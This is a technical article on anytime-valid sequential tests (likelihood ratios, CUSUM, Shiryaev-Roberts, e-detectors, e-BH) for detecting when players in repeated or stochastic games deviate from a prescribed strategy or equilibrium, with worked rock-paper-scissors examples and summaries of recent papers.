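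The observer doesn't need to know how the state changes from round to round, because the probabilities of moving between states are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. Whatever the next state is, the expected ratio for a complying agent in that state is 1, which is enough for Ville's result to apply.

With n players, the observer raises the alarm when any player's product reaches n/α. Each complying player then has at most an α/n chance of ever triggering an alarm, so the chance that any of them does is at most α. This protection costs little, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Monitoring 20 players instead of one adds about 51 moves to the average time needed to catch a rock-heavy player. (The same paper also has a test for observers who know the payoffs but not the prescribed strategy.)

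### How long detection takes

Gauthier and colleagues give an upper bound on the average number of rounds before the alarm:

E[τ] ≤ (log b + C) / KL̄,

where b is the alarm threshold, C is the largest amount by which a single move can change the log likelihood ratio, and KL̄ is the KL divergence averaged over the states that the deviating agent visits.

Just before the alarm, the log ratio was below log b, and the last move added at most C, so the log ratio at the alarm is at most log b + C. Each round adds KL̄ on average, so dividing the log ratio at the alarm by KL̄ gives the number of rounds.

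For the rock-heavy player with a threshold of 100, log b is 4.605, C is 0.405 and the KL divergence is 0.0589. If the ratio stopped at exactly 100, detection would take about 78 moves on average. The overshoot on the last move raises the bound to about 85 moves.

No other test could do much better. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any test with false-alarm rate α that is certain to catch the deviation eventually must take at least log(1/α)/KL observations on average. This bound holds when the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, as they do here. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the minimum average for the rock-heavy player is 78 moves.

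The formula also shows that reducing false alarms takes far fewer additional moves than detecting smaller deviations. The table gives the average number of moves needed, ignoring overshoot.

| Maximum false-alarm rate | Alarm threshold | Rock played with probability 1/2 | Rock played with probability 5/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 51 | 199 |
| 1% | 100 | 78 | 305 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 117 | 458 |
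| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 235 | 916 |

Lowering the allowed chance of a false alarm from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the detection delay, while halving the size of the deviation roughly quadruples it.

These delays are averages. With a threshold of 100, the standard deviation is about 50 moves. An observer who tests only once, after about 135 moves, can catch the rock-heavy player 95% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate. By then, the anytime-valid test has caught the player only about 87% of the time, but it usually catches the player much earlier than that and eventually does so in every case.

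### What the bound assumes

The bound requires several assumptions that the false-alarm guarantee does not. One is that the deviator never makes a forbidden move. Such a move would make C infinite, but it would only bring the alarm sooner.

The states must also recur in stable long-run proportions under the deviating policy, so that the average KL̄ describes the evidence the observer will collect. The bound assumes that play starts with the states in those proportions. If it doesn't, the observer must allow extra time for play to settle into them.

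The deviation must be present from the first round and stay the same. If an agent complies at first, the gambler loses nearly all its money and must win back those losses after a later deviation before the test can raise an alarm. The anytime-valid tests of Capitaine and colleagues also cover only unchanging deviations.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the next state as independent of everything that has happened before. The bound can therefore be too low in the many stochastic games where the current state strongly affects the next one. Rock-paper-scissors is not affected because it has only one state.

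Suppose a game has two states and switches between them with probability 1/1,000 in each round. The agent favours rock in one state and complies in the other. The game spends half its time in each state, so KL̄ is about 0.029 and the bound for a threshold of 100 is about 170 rounds. But half of all games start in the state where the agent complies, and they stay there for 1,000 rounds on average before there is anything to detect. The true average delay is therefore more than 500 rounds. A correct bound would add a constant for the time that the game can spend in uninformative states. This constant doesn't depend on the threshold, so the delay would still grow in proportion to log b.

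### When the deviation is unknown

So far the gambler has known exactly how the agent deviates. A gambler who bets on the wrong deviation can easily miss the real one. If the agent favours paper instead of rock, the gambler who bets on rock loses money about twice as fast as it would against a complying agent.

A gambler who correctly guesses the direction of a deviation can still overestimate its size. Suppose the agent plays rock with probability 5/12 and the gambler bets as if it were 1/2. The gambler's log wealth grows by only 0.0011 per move, so their wealth takes about 4,000 moves on average to reach 100, instead of the 305 it would take if they bet using the correct probability. If the agent plays rock less than about 41.5% of the time, the gambler's log wealth falls on average, and the alarm will probably never sound.

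The solution is to divide the initial unit of money among several gamblers who each bet on a different deviation. Gauthier and colleagues trace the modern form of this method to Herbert Robbins in 1970. Every gambler's bets are fair if the agent complies, so their combined wealth is still a martingale, and the observer can use the same alarm threshold. The combined wealth is an average of the likelihood ratios, weighted by each gambler's share of the initial money.

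If the gambler with the correct alternative starts with a share w of the money, they have to multiply it by b/w instead of b to trigger the alarm alone. This adds log(1/w) to the numerator of the bound. If three gamblers suspect a preference for rock, paper and scissors respectively, and each starts with 1/3, catching the rock-heavy player takes at most about 19 more moves on average. With a thousand equally weighted alternatives, it takes at most about 117 more.

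The observer has to average the gamblers' final wealth, not their individual bets. For repeated games, Gauthier and colleagues also describe a version that averages the likelihood ratios for each move and then multiplies these averages. This controls false alarms, but it amounts to betting on the average of the alternatives. The average of the three preferences for rock, paper and scissors is the prescribed strategy, so every average would be 1 and the test would never detect anything.

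An observer can even spread the money evenly over all possible strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, this is equivalent to a single gambler who learns from the record. After n moves, of which r were rock, the gambler puts a share (r + 1)/(n + 3) of the money on rock, and sets the shares for paper and scissors the same way. If rock makes up half of the record and paper and scissors a quarter each, this gambler's wealth reaches 100 after about 150 moves. Someone who knew the deviation in advance would need only 78, but this gambler will also catch a player who favours paper or deviates from the prescribed frequencies in any other fixed way.

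Any test that must detect arbitrarily small deviations has an additional, unavoidable delay. Agrawal and colleagues show that, for a fixed false-alarm rate, the average delay must grow at least as fast as (1/KL) log log(1/KL) for some sequence of ever smaller deviations. The log log factor grows extremely slowly and is only about 2.6 when the KL divergence is one in a million, so the 1/KL factor still accounts for most of the delay in detecting a small deviation.

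### Two experiments on a grid

Gauthier and colleagues tested their method in two simulated games to see how the delay depends on the size of the deviation, ε. They defined ε as the weight that an agent gives to some other policy, so an agent with ε = 0.1 mixes 90% of the prescribed policy with 10% of the other one.

For small ε, the KL divergence is approximately

(ε²/2) Σ (q − p)²/p,

where p and q are the probabilities of each action under the prescribed policy and the other policy. No term in ε itself appears, because the changes in the probabilities sum to zero. The average delay should therefore grow as 1/ε², which is the same inverse-square rule as for the chi-square test.

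The first game was a form of soccer on a 5 × 4 grid. An attacker tries to carry the ball to the goal while a defender, whose moves fail a quarter of the time, tries to take it. The researchers computed an equilibrium, but it gave some actions a probability of zero, and a single such action would have ended the test. They therefore prescribed a smoothed version of the equilibrium, mixed with 5% uniformly random play, which gave each of the five actions a probability of at least 1%.

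The attacker deviated towards a timid policy, which removed 90% of the probability of moving towards the goal and split it between retreating and waiting. Under the prescribed policy, an attacker with a clear path moved towards the goal with probability 0.96. This fell only to about 0.92 at the smallest deviation (ε = 0.05), and to about 0.53 at the largest (ε = 0.5).

Gauthier and colleagues ran 150 trials for each of five deviation sizes, with an observer who knew the exact deviation and raised the alarm at a likelihood ratio of 20. They found that the average delay followed the 1/ε² curve. They set the curve's height to match the result at ε = 0.5, so the experiment tested how the delay changes with ε, but not whether the theory predicts its absolute size.

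The match is a little surprising because the rule is accurate only for small deviations. When the path is clear, the probabilities above imply that the KL divergence is about 36 times as large at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 0.05, while the rule predicts a factor of 100. Other situations in the game may behave differently, but the result is better read as support for the general trend than as a precise measurement.

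In the second game, three predators chase one prey on a 10 × 10 grid. The predator under suspicion was supposed to follow a random walk, choosing each of five actions with probability 0.2. When it deviated, it chased the prey some of the time. Chasing works better than a random walk for a predator that wants to catch the prey, so the prescribed policy was not an equilibrium strategy and the experiment tested compliance with an arbitrary rule.

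This time the observer didn't know ε. The true value ranged from 0.05 to 0.8, and the observer averaged the likelihood ratios for five candidate values (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). The delay again grew as 1/ε². The observer still knew what chasing looked like, so only the size of the deviation was unknown.

One sample game shows why checking after every move matters. With ε = 0.6, the combined likelihood ratio rose to 30.2 after eight moves, passing the threshold of 20. The predator then moved away from the prey and stayed still for a turn, and the ratio fell to 4.5. An observer who checked only after the tenth move would have missed the alarm.

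The choice of candidates also limits how small a deviation this observer can detect. A gambler who bets on twice the true ε has almost no growth in log wealth, just as one who expects rock half the time earns almost nothing from an agent who plays it with probability 5/12. The smallest candidate was 0.1, so at ε = 0.05 even the best gambler was close to breaking even. For much smaller deviations, all five gamblers would lose money on average, and the observer would probably never raise the alarm. To catch them, the observer would have to add smaller candidates, and a candidate given a share w of the money lowers its starting log wealth by log(1/w).

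## What if the agent follows the strategy at first and switches later?

The anytime-valid tests described so far multiply likelihood ratios from the first move, so if an agent follows the strategy at first and deviates later, its early moves delay the alarm. Gauthier and colleagues exclude this case for repeated games by assuming that one fixed strategy produces the whole record.

In rock-paper-scissors, each compliant move lowers the log likelihood ratio for the rock-heavy strategy by 0.057 on average, so 1,000 compliant moves lower it by about 57. If the agent then starts to favour rock, the log ratio rises by an average of 0.059 per move. It must rise by about 61 for the likelihood ratio to reach a threshold of 100, which takes about 1,040 moves on average. An agent that favoured rock from the start would trigger the same alarm after about 78 moves. Each compliant move adds nearly one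 move to the delay, so an agent that complies for 10,000 moves can then deviate for almost 10,000 more before triggering the alarm.

Catching such a switch is a problem that statisticians call change detection. The oldest method, which Walter Shewhart developed for factory quality control, tests each observation or batch separately. The agent's earlier compliance therefore can't hide a new deviation, but the observer also throws away any evidence of deviation in earlier batches. That loss is serious when the deviation is small and each batch contains little evidence.

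### Resetting the evidence

In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a rule that keeps evidence of deviation and discards evidence of compliance. It is known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". The observer adds up the log likelihood ratios as before, but resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with W₀ = 0,

where ℓₙ is the log likelihood ratio of move n. The observer raises the alarm when Wₙ reaches log b, where b is the alarm threshold.

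The table follows the rule through ten moves of rock-paper-scissors.

| Move | Log ratio of the move | Ordinary sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | −0.288 | −0.288 | 0 |
| Rock | +0.405 | 0.118 | 0.405 |
| Rock | +0.405 | 0.523 | 0.811 |
| Scissors | −0.288 | 0.236 | 0.523 |
| Rock | +0.405 | 0.641 | 0.929 |
| Paper | −0.288 | 0.353 | 0.641 |
| Paper | −0.288 | 0.066 | 0.353 |
| Scissors | −0.288 | −0.222 | 0.066 |
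| Paper | −0.288 | −0.510 | 0 |
| Rock | +0.405 | −0.104 | 0.405 |

The ninth move would have taken the CUSUM to −0.222, so the observer resets it to zero. If the agent started to favour rock at move 10, the ordinary sum would first have to rise by 0.510 to get back to zero, while the CUSUM would already be there. After 1,000 compliant moves, the ordinary sum would typically be 57 below zero and the CUSUM would still be close to zero.

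Wₙ is also the highest log likelihood ratio the observer could get by starting the test at any earlier move. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this amounts to estimating when the change happened and testing only the moves since then. The last move at which the CUSUM was zero is therefore a natural place for an investigator to start when the alarm sounds.

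### False alarms and the worst-case delay

The usual measure of false alarms for such a rule is the mean time between false alarms, γ, which is the average number of moves a complying agent makes before triggering an alarm. If the observer restarts the rule after every false alarm, γ is also the average number of moves between false alarms.

Detection delay is harder to summarise, because it depends on when the agent switches and what the record looked like just before. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst case:

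sup E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | the moves before ν],

where ν is the first move of the deviation, T is the move at which the alarm sounds, and the ⁺ means that negative values count as zero. The supremum, written sup, is the largest value over every possible starting point ν and every possible earlier record. For CUSUM, the worst case is a switch when the sum is zero, since any evidence left over from chance runs of rock only brings the alarm sooner. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder measure, which takes the worst starting point but averages over the earlier records that raised no alarm.

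Lorden proved that when γ is large, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below log γ / KL, and that CUSUM with a threshold of b = γ achieves this bound. As *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts, George Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, not only in the limit of large γ. Both results assume that the moves are independent and that the observer knows the strategy the agent will switch to.

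For the rock-heavy player and a mean time between false alarms of γ = 10,000 moves, log γ / KL is 9.21/0.0589, or about 156 moves. The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 39 moves.

The figure of 156 moves is conservative. With a threshold of 10,000, the worst-case average delay is about 145 moves, and the mean time between false alarms is about 240,000 moves. An observer who wants a mean time of only 10,000 can lower the threshold to about 425, which cuts the delay to about 91 moves. This shorter delay doesn't contradict Lorden's bound, which is accurate only for very large γ. The gap of about 65 moves between the formula and the best possible delay stays roughly constant as γ grows, so it eventually becomes small relative to the delay.

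### A new gambler at every move

The Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds up the evidence from all possible starting points, where CUSUM uses only the strongest. Suppose a new gambler with 1 unit of money joins before every move, and all the gamblers bet that the agent favours rock. CUSUM follows the richest gambler, while Shiryaev-Roberts follows their total wealth:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × Lₙ, with R₀ = 0,

where Lₙ is the likelihood ratio of move n. The observer raises the alarm when Rₙ reaches b.

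False alarms are rare in this version. If the agent complies, the alarm takes at least b moves on average to go off. This is because all the bets are then fair, so the gamblers' expected total wealth equals the money they have brought in, which is 1 unit per move. They have at least b units when the alarm goes off, so on average they must have brought in at least b units by then.

With a threshold of 10,000, the true mean time between false alarms in rock-paper-scissors is about 11,800 moves, and the rule catches the rock-heavy player within about 100 moves on average, even in the worst case. Shiryaev-Roberts tracks the gamblers' total wealth, which is never less than the wealth of the richest gambler, which CUSUM tracks. Shiryaev-Roberts therefore never raises the alarm later than CUSUM at the same threshold. CUSUM is faster only if the observer can calculate how far to lower its threshold,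 which requires a precise model of compliant play.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend the argument to cases where the observer has no such model. An e-detector is a nonnegative measure of evidence M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ when the agent complies. In other words, the expected evidence never exceeds the expected number of moves so far. An e-value's expected value can't exceed 1, whereas an e-detector's allowance grows by 1 with every move. The gamblers' total wealth is an e-detector, and the proof above works for any other.

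Suppose the rules allow any strategy that plays rock with probability at most 1/3 in each round. The observer then has no single prescribed strategy to use in a likelihood ratio. But a gambler who bets on rock as before still multiplies their money by 3/2 when the agent plays rock and by 3/4 otherwise, and the expected multiplier is at most 1 under every permitted strategy. The same rule and threshold therefore still work, even if the agent keeps switching between permitted strategies.

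Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that played badly in the 2010–11 season. They tested for a rise in the team's average points margin from −1 or worse to more than +1, and assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points. They set the mean time between false alarms to at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons. The method raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

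Many false alarms can come early even when the average time between them is long. Suppose an observer tosses a coin at the first move, raises the alarm at once on heads, and otherwise raises it at move 20,000. The mean time between false alarms is 10,000 moves, but the observer immediately accuses half of all complying agents. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that e-detectors prevent this. With an alarm threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t moves is at most t/b, so a threshold of 10,000 allows at most a 1% chance in the first 100 moves. The bound also holds if the observer decides during the game when to stop watching, with t replaced by the average number of moves watched.

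### Why a false alarm eventually comes

If run for long enough, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts will both raise a false alarm on every complying agent. With a threshold of 10,000, 23 rocks in a row are enough to take the CUSUM from zero to an alarm. A complying agent has the same tiny chance of playing only rocks in every block of 23 moves, whatever it played before, so over infinitely many blocks it is certain to do so eventually. Less extreme runs of luck will usually trigger the alarm much sooner.

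The ordinary test avoids this because a complying agent's log ratio keeps falling, so a false alarm requires an increasingly unlikely run of actions. CUSUM lacks that protection because it resets the sum.

For rules like CUSUM, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is 10,000 moves, a complying agent has about a 10% chance of an alarm in the first 1,000 moves and a 63% chance in the first 10,000. An observer watching 100 such agents should expect a false alarm about once every 100 rounds. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate an agent, but a poor reason to penalize it permanently.

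An observer who needs a lifetime limit on false alarms can divide a single unit of money among the gamblers. For example, the gambler who starts at move s could receive 1/(s(s + 1)), since these shares add up to 1 over all s. The gamblers' combined wealth is then an ordinary martingale, so an observer who raises an alarm when it reaches 100 will ever accuse at most 1% of complying agents. If the agent switches to the rock-heavy strategy after 1,000 moves, the gambler who starts at move 1,001 has about a millionth of a unit and must multiply it by 100 million to reach 100, which takes about 320 moves. If the agent switches after a million moves, it takes about 550.

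The table compares the rules for an agent that switches to the rock-heavy strategy after 1,000 compliant moves.

| Rule | Threshold b | Guarantee for a complying agent | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio from the first move | 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm | About 1,040 |
| One unit divided among all starting points | 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm | At most about 320 |
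| CUSUM | 10,000 | At least 10,000 moves between false alarms on average | At most about 145 |
| CUSUM with a lowered threshold | 425 | About 10,000 moves between false alarms on average | At most about 91 |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | 10,000 | At least 10,000 moves between false alarms on average | At most about 100 |

Dividing the money this way makes the delay grow with the logarithm of the time before the switch. Shin and colleagues point out that the worst-case delay is therefore infinite, because an agent can always wait longer before it switches. In practice, the delay grows slowly enough that the lifetime guarantee may well be worth the extra moves, especially if a false accusation would do serious harm.

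A lifetime limit on the chance of a false accusation delays detection more when the observer doesn't know the prescribed strategy and looks for any change in behaviour. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that the average delay is then infinite. An agent that had always played the new strategy would count as compliant, so the rule must have a good chance of never accusing it. When an agent switches to that strategy, there is therefore some chance that the alarm will never sound, which makes the average infinite. They prove instead that the delay is very likely to stay below a bound that grows with the logarithm of the switching time.

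Capitaine and colleagues face a similar choice in games where players punish deviators permanently. They propose one test that runs from the first move and another that tests each fixed-size batch of moves separately. The batch test can deter agents from changing strategy during the game, but it sets no limit on false punishments over the whole game.

### When the mediator is corrupted

The agent that switches can also be the mediator, the third party that recommends moves in a correlated equilibrium, rather than a player. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies this case. Its main example is a map service that recommends routes to drivers. Drivers follow the recommendations because they trust the service to draw them from a known distribution, and an attacker who takes over the service can exploit that trust.

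In this model, the mediator draws its recommendations from the equilibrium distribution π in each round. Starting at some unknown round, an attacker replaces π with another fixed distribution to harm one player, the victim. All the players keep following the recommendations. The victim knows π but doesn't see the other players' recommendations, so it has to detect the attack from its own payoffs.

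Kazari and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game between attacker and victim. The victim chooses when to raise the alarm, and loses either the total harm the attack does before then or, if the alarm is false, a large penalty C. A very mild attack could go undetected almost forever and do unlimited total harm, so in the model the attacker must lower the victim's average payoff by at least ε per round.

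The attacker wants to do as much harm as possible for a given KL divergence, because the divergence determines how soon the victim notices. Kazari and colleagues prove that the best attacks have the form

τ(u) ∝ π(u) e^(−θu),

where u is the victim's payoff and θ sets the strength of the attack. The attacker makes every outcome rarer according to how much the victim likes it, and doesn't create any outcomes that π rules out.

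The weakest attack the model allows does the most total harm. For small attacks, doubling the harm per round roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so the victim detects the attack in about a quarter of the time and loses about half as much overall.

An ordinary CUSUM requires a known θ, which the victim doesn't have. A generalised CUSUM instead takes the highest log likelihood ratio over every possible starting round and every permitted θ. In practice, the victim runs an ordinary CUSUM against the weakest permitted attack. It also checks, for each k up to a maximum, whether its total payoff over the last k rounds has fallen below a limit. This second check catches stronger attacks sooner.

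Kazari and colleagues prove that as the penalty C grows, this rule becomes the victim's best defence against attacks of the form above. They also prove that the weakest permitted attack guarantees the attacker the most harm when the attacker doesn't know how the victim will respond. But an attacker who knows that the victim uses this rule might do better with an attack of some other form, and the theorems don't bound how much better.

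As C grows, the probability of a false alarm within any fixed number of rounds tends to zero. In a supporting claim, they write that the probability of ever raising a false alarm also tends to zero. This is wrong as stated, because they also show that the mean time between false alarms is finite, which makes a false alarm certain eventually.

They tested the rule in two games. The first is a two-player version of chicken with three actions per player, and its equilibrium gives each player an average of 6.08 per round. The attacker had to lower the victim's average by at least 0.5, which corresponds to θ = 0.07. They ran 1,000 episodes of up to 100,000 rounds for each of several attacks. With a mean time between false alarms of 50,000 rounds, the victim took around 500 rounds to detect the weakest attack and lost less than 250 in total.

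The formula log γ / KL gives an estimate of about 600 rounds here, which is again somewhat high. Kazari and colleagues compare the loss of 250 with the roughly 300,000 that the victim would earn in 50,000 rounds, which makes the loss look negligible. They also note that over 500 rounds, it would be about 8% of the victim's expected payoff.

Stronger attacks did less total harm, as the theory predicts. With an attack at θ = 0.1, the victim loses about 0.71 per round, but the attack has twice the KL divergence of the weakest one, so by the same formula the total loss is about 30% smaller. The rule also worked against a randomly chosen attack from outside the family, although that is a much easier test than an attack designed to defeat the rule.

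The second game uses a standard model of the road network in Sioux Falls, with 24 nodes and 76 edges. Each of 528 players sends goods between two nodes by one of five routes and wants to minimise the total travel time. There are 5⁵²⁸ combinations of routes, too many to calculate a correlated equilibrium directly, so Kazari and colleagues used a learning algorithm to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. They sorted the victim's payoffs into 1,000 bins so that the victim could estimate how likely each bin was.

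The victim's average payoff in this game was 4.77 after rescaling, and the attacker had to lower it by at least 0.1 per round. The weakest attack had θ = 0.18, and the two stronger ones had θ = 0.48 and θ = 0.88. Kazari and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of 10,000 rounds for each attack, and report that the rule detected the attacks promptly and limited the harm. The weakest attack can still take many rounds to detect, because its KL divergence is only about 0.009. If false alarms are 5,000 rounds apart on average, the approximate detection delay, log γ / KL, is about 950 rounds, nearly a tenth of an episode.

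The experiment shows that the victim can use the method in a very large game, because the method requires only the distribution of the victim's own payoffs. But this depends on all 528 players following their recommendations. If some stopped, the victim's payoffs might fall in much the same way, and the victim could not tell from the alarm whether the mediator or the other players had changed.

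## Can the observer test for equilibrium without knowing the strategy?

The change-detection tests all require a description of compliant play, and often none is available. An observer who knows the payoffs can still check whether some player would have earned more by playing differently, which should not be possible in equilibrium.

Gauriot and colleagues addressed a limited version of this question by comparing the win rates of tennis serves to the two sides. That comparison covers only the actions players use, but a full test must also cover the actions they avoid.

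### Checking a finished record

*Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, by Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, gives a test for a fixed number of rounds. The observer counts how often each player chose each action and treats these frequencies as the players' strategies. The observer then uses the payoffs to calculate how much each player could gain by switching to a single best action. If nobody could gain more than ε/2 per round, the observer reports an equilibrium.

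The test is very likely to be right if play is an exact Nash equilibrium, or if some player could gain more than ε. In between, it may give either answer. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is enough to watch

k > (72/ε²) × [ln(m + 1) + ln n + ln(1/α) + ln(24/ε)]

rounds, where n is the number of players, m is the number of actions each of them has, and α is the allowed probability of error.

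Suppose that a win at rock-paper-scissors pays 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. The opponent of the rock-heavy player could then gain 1/8 per round by always playing paper. To detect this with ε = 0.12 and a 1% error rate, the formula requires about 60,000 rounds. That figure is very conservative, but it grows slowly with the size of the game, reaching about 107,000 for 100 players with 1,000 actions each. The growth is slow because, although the observer has to get n × m comparisons right, the chance of a serious error in any one of them falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

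Gauthier and colleagues write that testing for equilibrium requires knowing the players' joint strategy, but Babichenko and colleagues assume that the observer sees only the players' actions. Besides these actions, the observer needs to know only the payoffs.

Correlated equilibria take longer to test, because a player may gain by responding differently to each recommendation. Babichenko and colleagues prove that any test needs at least √(m/2) rounds in the worst case. Their proof uses a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and name a number, which doesn't affect the payoffs. In one version of play, both always name the same number and their coins are random. In the other, the number determines both coins, so a player told which number to name could work out the opponent's coin and win. The two versions look identical until a number comes up twice, which takes about √m rounds.

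Gauthier and colleagues state that their test's detection time grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, even for correlated equilibria. This cannot be true for every violation, because no test can usually stop much sooner than the √(m/2) bound allows.

### A bet on each alternative

Like any fixed-sample test, this one is not safe to repeat as the record grows. Gauthier and colleagues solve the problem by turning the payoff comparison into a bet. For each player and each alternative action, they calculate

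X = (payoff the player received) − (payoff the alternative would have earned against the same moves by the others).

X is negative in rounds where the alternative would have done better. In equilibrium, no fixed alternative does better on average, so the mean of X is at least zero. A gambler who thinks that the alternative is better multiplies their wealth by

1 − λX

after each round, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the bet. Since X lies between −1 and 1, the gambler's wealth can never become negative. In equilibrium the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the wealth is a supermartingale, and Ville's result limits how often it ever becomes large.

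Each alternative of each player has its own gambler, who tests the hypothesis that the player could not gain from that alternative. With M hypotheses in total, the observer raises the alarm when any gambler's wealth reaches M/α. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α.

Two rock-paper-scissors players have six alternatives between them, so a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 600. If one player plays rock too often and the other complies, the gambler who bets that the complying player should switch to paper makes money. With the best choice of λ, about 0.35, this gambler takes about 290 rounds to reach 600. A likelihood-ratio test built from both the prescribed strategy and the deviation would take about 90 rounds to catch the same player at the same false-alarm rate. The payoff test is slower partly because it uses only the deviation's effect on payoffs, which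 also depend on the other player's random moves.

The observer seldom knows the best λ, but can again divide the money, this time evenly over all values of λ from 0 to 1. This raises the delay in the example to roughly 330 rounds. Gauthier and colleagues prove that with this division the average delay is at most

12 × [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2)] / η²,

where b is the threshold and η is the average gain per round from the best alternative. The delay is therefore of order log(M/α)/η². Here the bound is almost 7,900 rounds, so its value lies in showing how the delay grows and not in predicting its length.

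### Why small gains need a margin

The delay has no upper limit if η can be arbitrarily small. In an example from the same paper, two players repeat the same actions every round, and one earns 0.5 when another action would have earned 0.5 + η. Even without randomness, the gambler's wealth grows by a factor of at most 1 + η per round. If η is 0.001 and the threshold is 400, the alarm takes about 6,000 rounds. When the players' choices are random, noise also hides small gains, and the delay can grow with 1/η² instead of 1/η.

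Gauthier and colleagues therefore promise detection only for violations worth at least some margin η. The observer can run the test without choosing η, which determines only how soon to expect the alarm.

### The most cautious bet

If the observer knows only that the average gain is at least η, the safest choice is λ = η. This gives the fastest growth in the worst case, where X is always −1 or 1 and the gambler wins only slightly more often than they lose. If η is 0.1, the gambler wins 55% of the time in that case, and betting λ = 0.4 would lose money in the long run.

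In most games, the observer's task is easier than this. Gauthier and colleagues study a two-player game with two actions per player, in which the first player's payoffs are as follows.

| First player's action | Second player chooses left | Second player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Bottom | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The second player chooses left with probability 10/11, so the first player should always choose top, but does so only 80% of the time. X is 0 when the first player chooses top. When the first player chooses bottom, X is −0.6 if the second player chooses left and 0.5 if right. These two cases have probabilities of about 0.182 and 0.018, so the mean of X is −0.1.

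The gambler neither wins nor loses in most rounds, but wins ten times as often as they lose. A bet of λ = 0.1 is too small to take full advantage of this. With a threshold of 20, the average delays, ignoring overshoot, are as follows.

| λ | Average growth in log wealth per round | Rounds to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0097 | 310 |
| 0.4 | 0.0351 | 85 |
| 1 | 0.0729 | 41 |
| 5/3 | 0.0934 | 32 |

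Growth is fastest at λ = 5/3, but Gauthier and colleagues limit λ to 1. In general, they need that limit to keep the gambler's wealth from becoming negative when X is 1. But an observer who knows these payoffs also knows that X can't exceed 0.5 for this alternative, so any λ up to 2 is safe, including 5/3.

Cautious betting also explains why the test raised so few false alarms in their first experiment. They simulated 300 games of 4,000 rounds in which both players followed the equilibrium, with λ = 0.05 and an allowed false-alarm rate of 20%. The test raised a false alarm in 3 games, or 1%. When they increased λ to 0.4, the rate rose to 15.3%.

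### Many hypotheses at once

The threshold M/α controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm among all the hypotheses. In a large game this threshold is hard to reach, because one gambler must reach it alone and moderate winnings by many others don't count.

The false discovery rate is a looser standard. It is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counted as zero if there are no alarms. Gauthier and colleagues control it with a rule called e-BH, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas adapted in 2022 from a method for p-values. The rule rejects k hypotheses if at least k gamblers each have M/(kα) or more. With 60 hypotheses and α = 0.2, a single gambler needs 300 to trigger an alarm, but two need only 150 each and fifteen only 20 each.

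To see why this works, suppose the observer rejects k hypotheses. Each false rejection adds 1/k to the false share. The gambler for that hypothesis has wealth of at least M/(kα), so 1/k is at most α/M times that wealth. A gambler whose hypothesis is true has expected wealth of at most 1, and there are at most M such gamblers, so the expected false share is at most α.

The proof depends on using every gambler's current wealth at one common stopping time. Reviewers found a mistake in the original procedure, and the published version applies the rule this way. Combining each gambler's highest wealth so far would be unsafe, because the expected value of a maximum can exceed 1 even when every bet is fair. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives an example with two true hypotheses where this raises the false discovery rate to about 1.08α.

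That excess is small, but under the current-wealth rule, evidence that would have triggered an alarm yesterday may not do so today if the observer kept watching. Tavyrikov and colleagues show that the observer can keep old evidence by discounting it, for instance by replacing a maximum wealth of E with √E − 1. The discount is large, since a gambler who once had 400 then counts as having 19.

A second condition is that each gambler's bets must be fair given everyone's past moves. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that the observer decides when to stop by looking at all the gamblers together, so fairness given one player's own record is not always enough. The test of Gauthier and colleagues meets this condition because they assume that rounds are independent and define every bet relative to the full record.

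An observer who only wants to know whether play is in equilibrium loses nothing by using the looser standard. If play is in equilibrium, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of raising any alarm, which is still at most α. This observer can do even better by averaging the wealth of all M gamblers and raising the alarm when the average reaches 1/α. Whenever e-BH rejects k hypotheses, those k gamblers have at least M/α between them, so the average has already reached 1/α. But e-BH also identifies which hypotheses to reject.

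### Twenty players

Gauthier and colleagues first compared the two standards in the game where each player has two actions, after changing the strategies so that each player could gain about 0.03 per round by switching to one alternative. The e-BH rule was never slower than the family-wise rule and was on average 1.15 times as fast.

The difference was larger in a rock-paper-scissors game with 20 players, each of whom plays one move per round against all the others and receives the average payoff. Fifteen players complied by choosing each move with probability 1/3. The other five chose rock with probability 0.6 and paper and scissors with probability 0.2 each. The researchers ran 200 trials of 3,000 rounds with 60 hypotheses, an α of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05. The family-wise rule raised the alarm after 2,025 rounds on average, and e-BH after 1,248.

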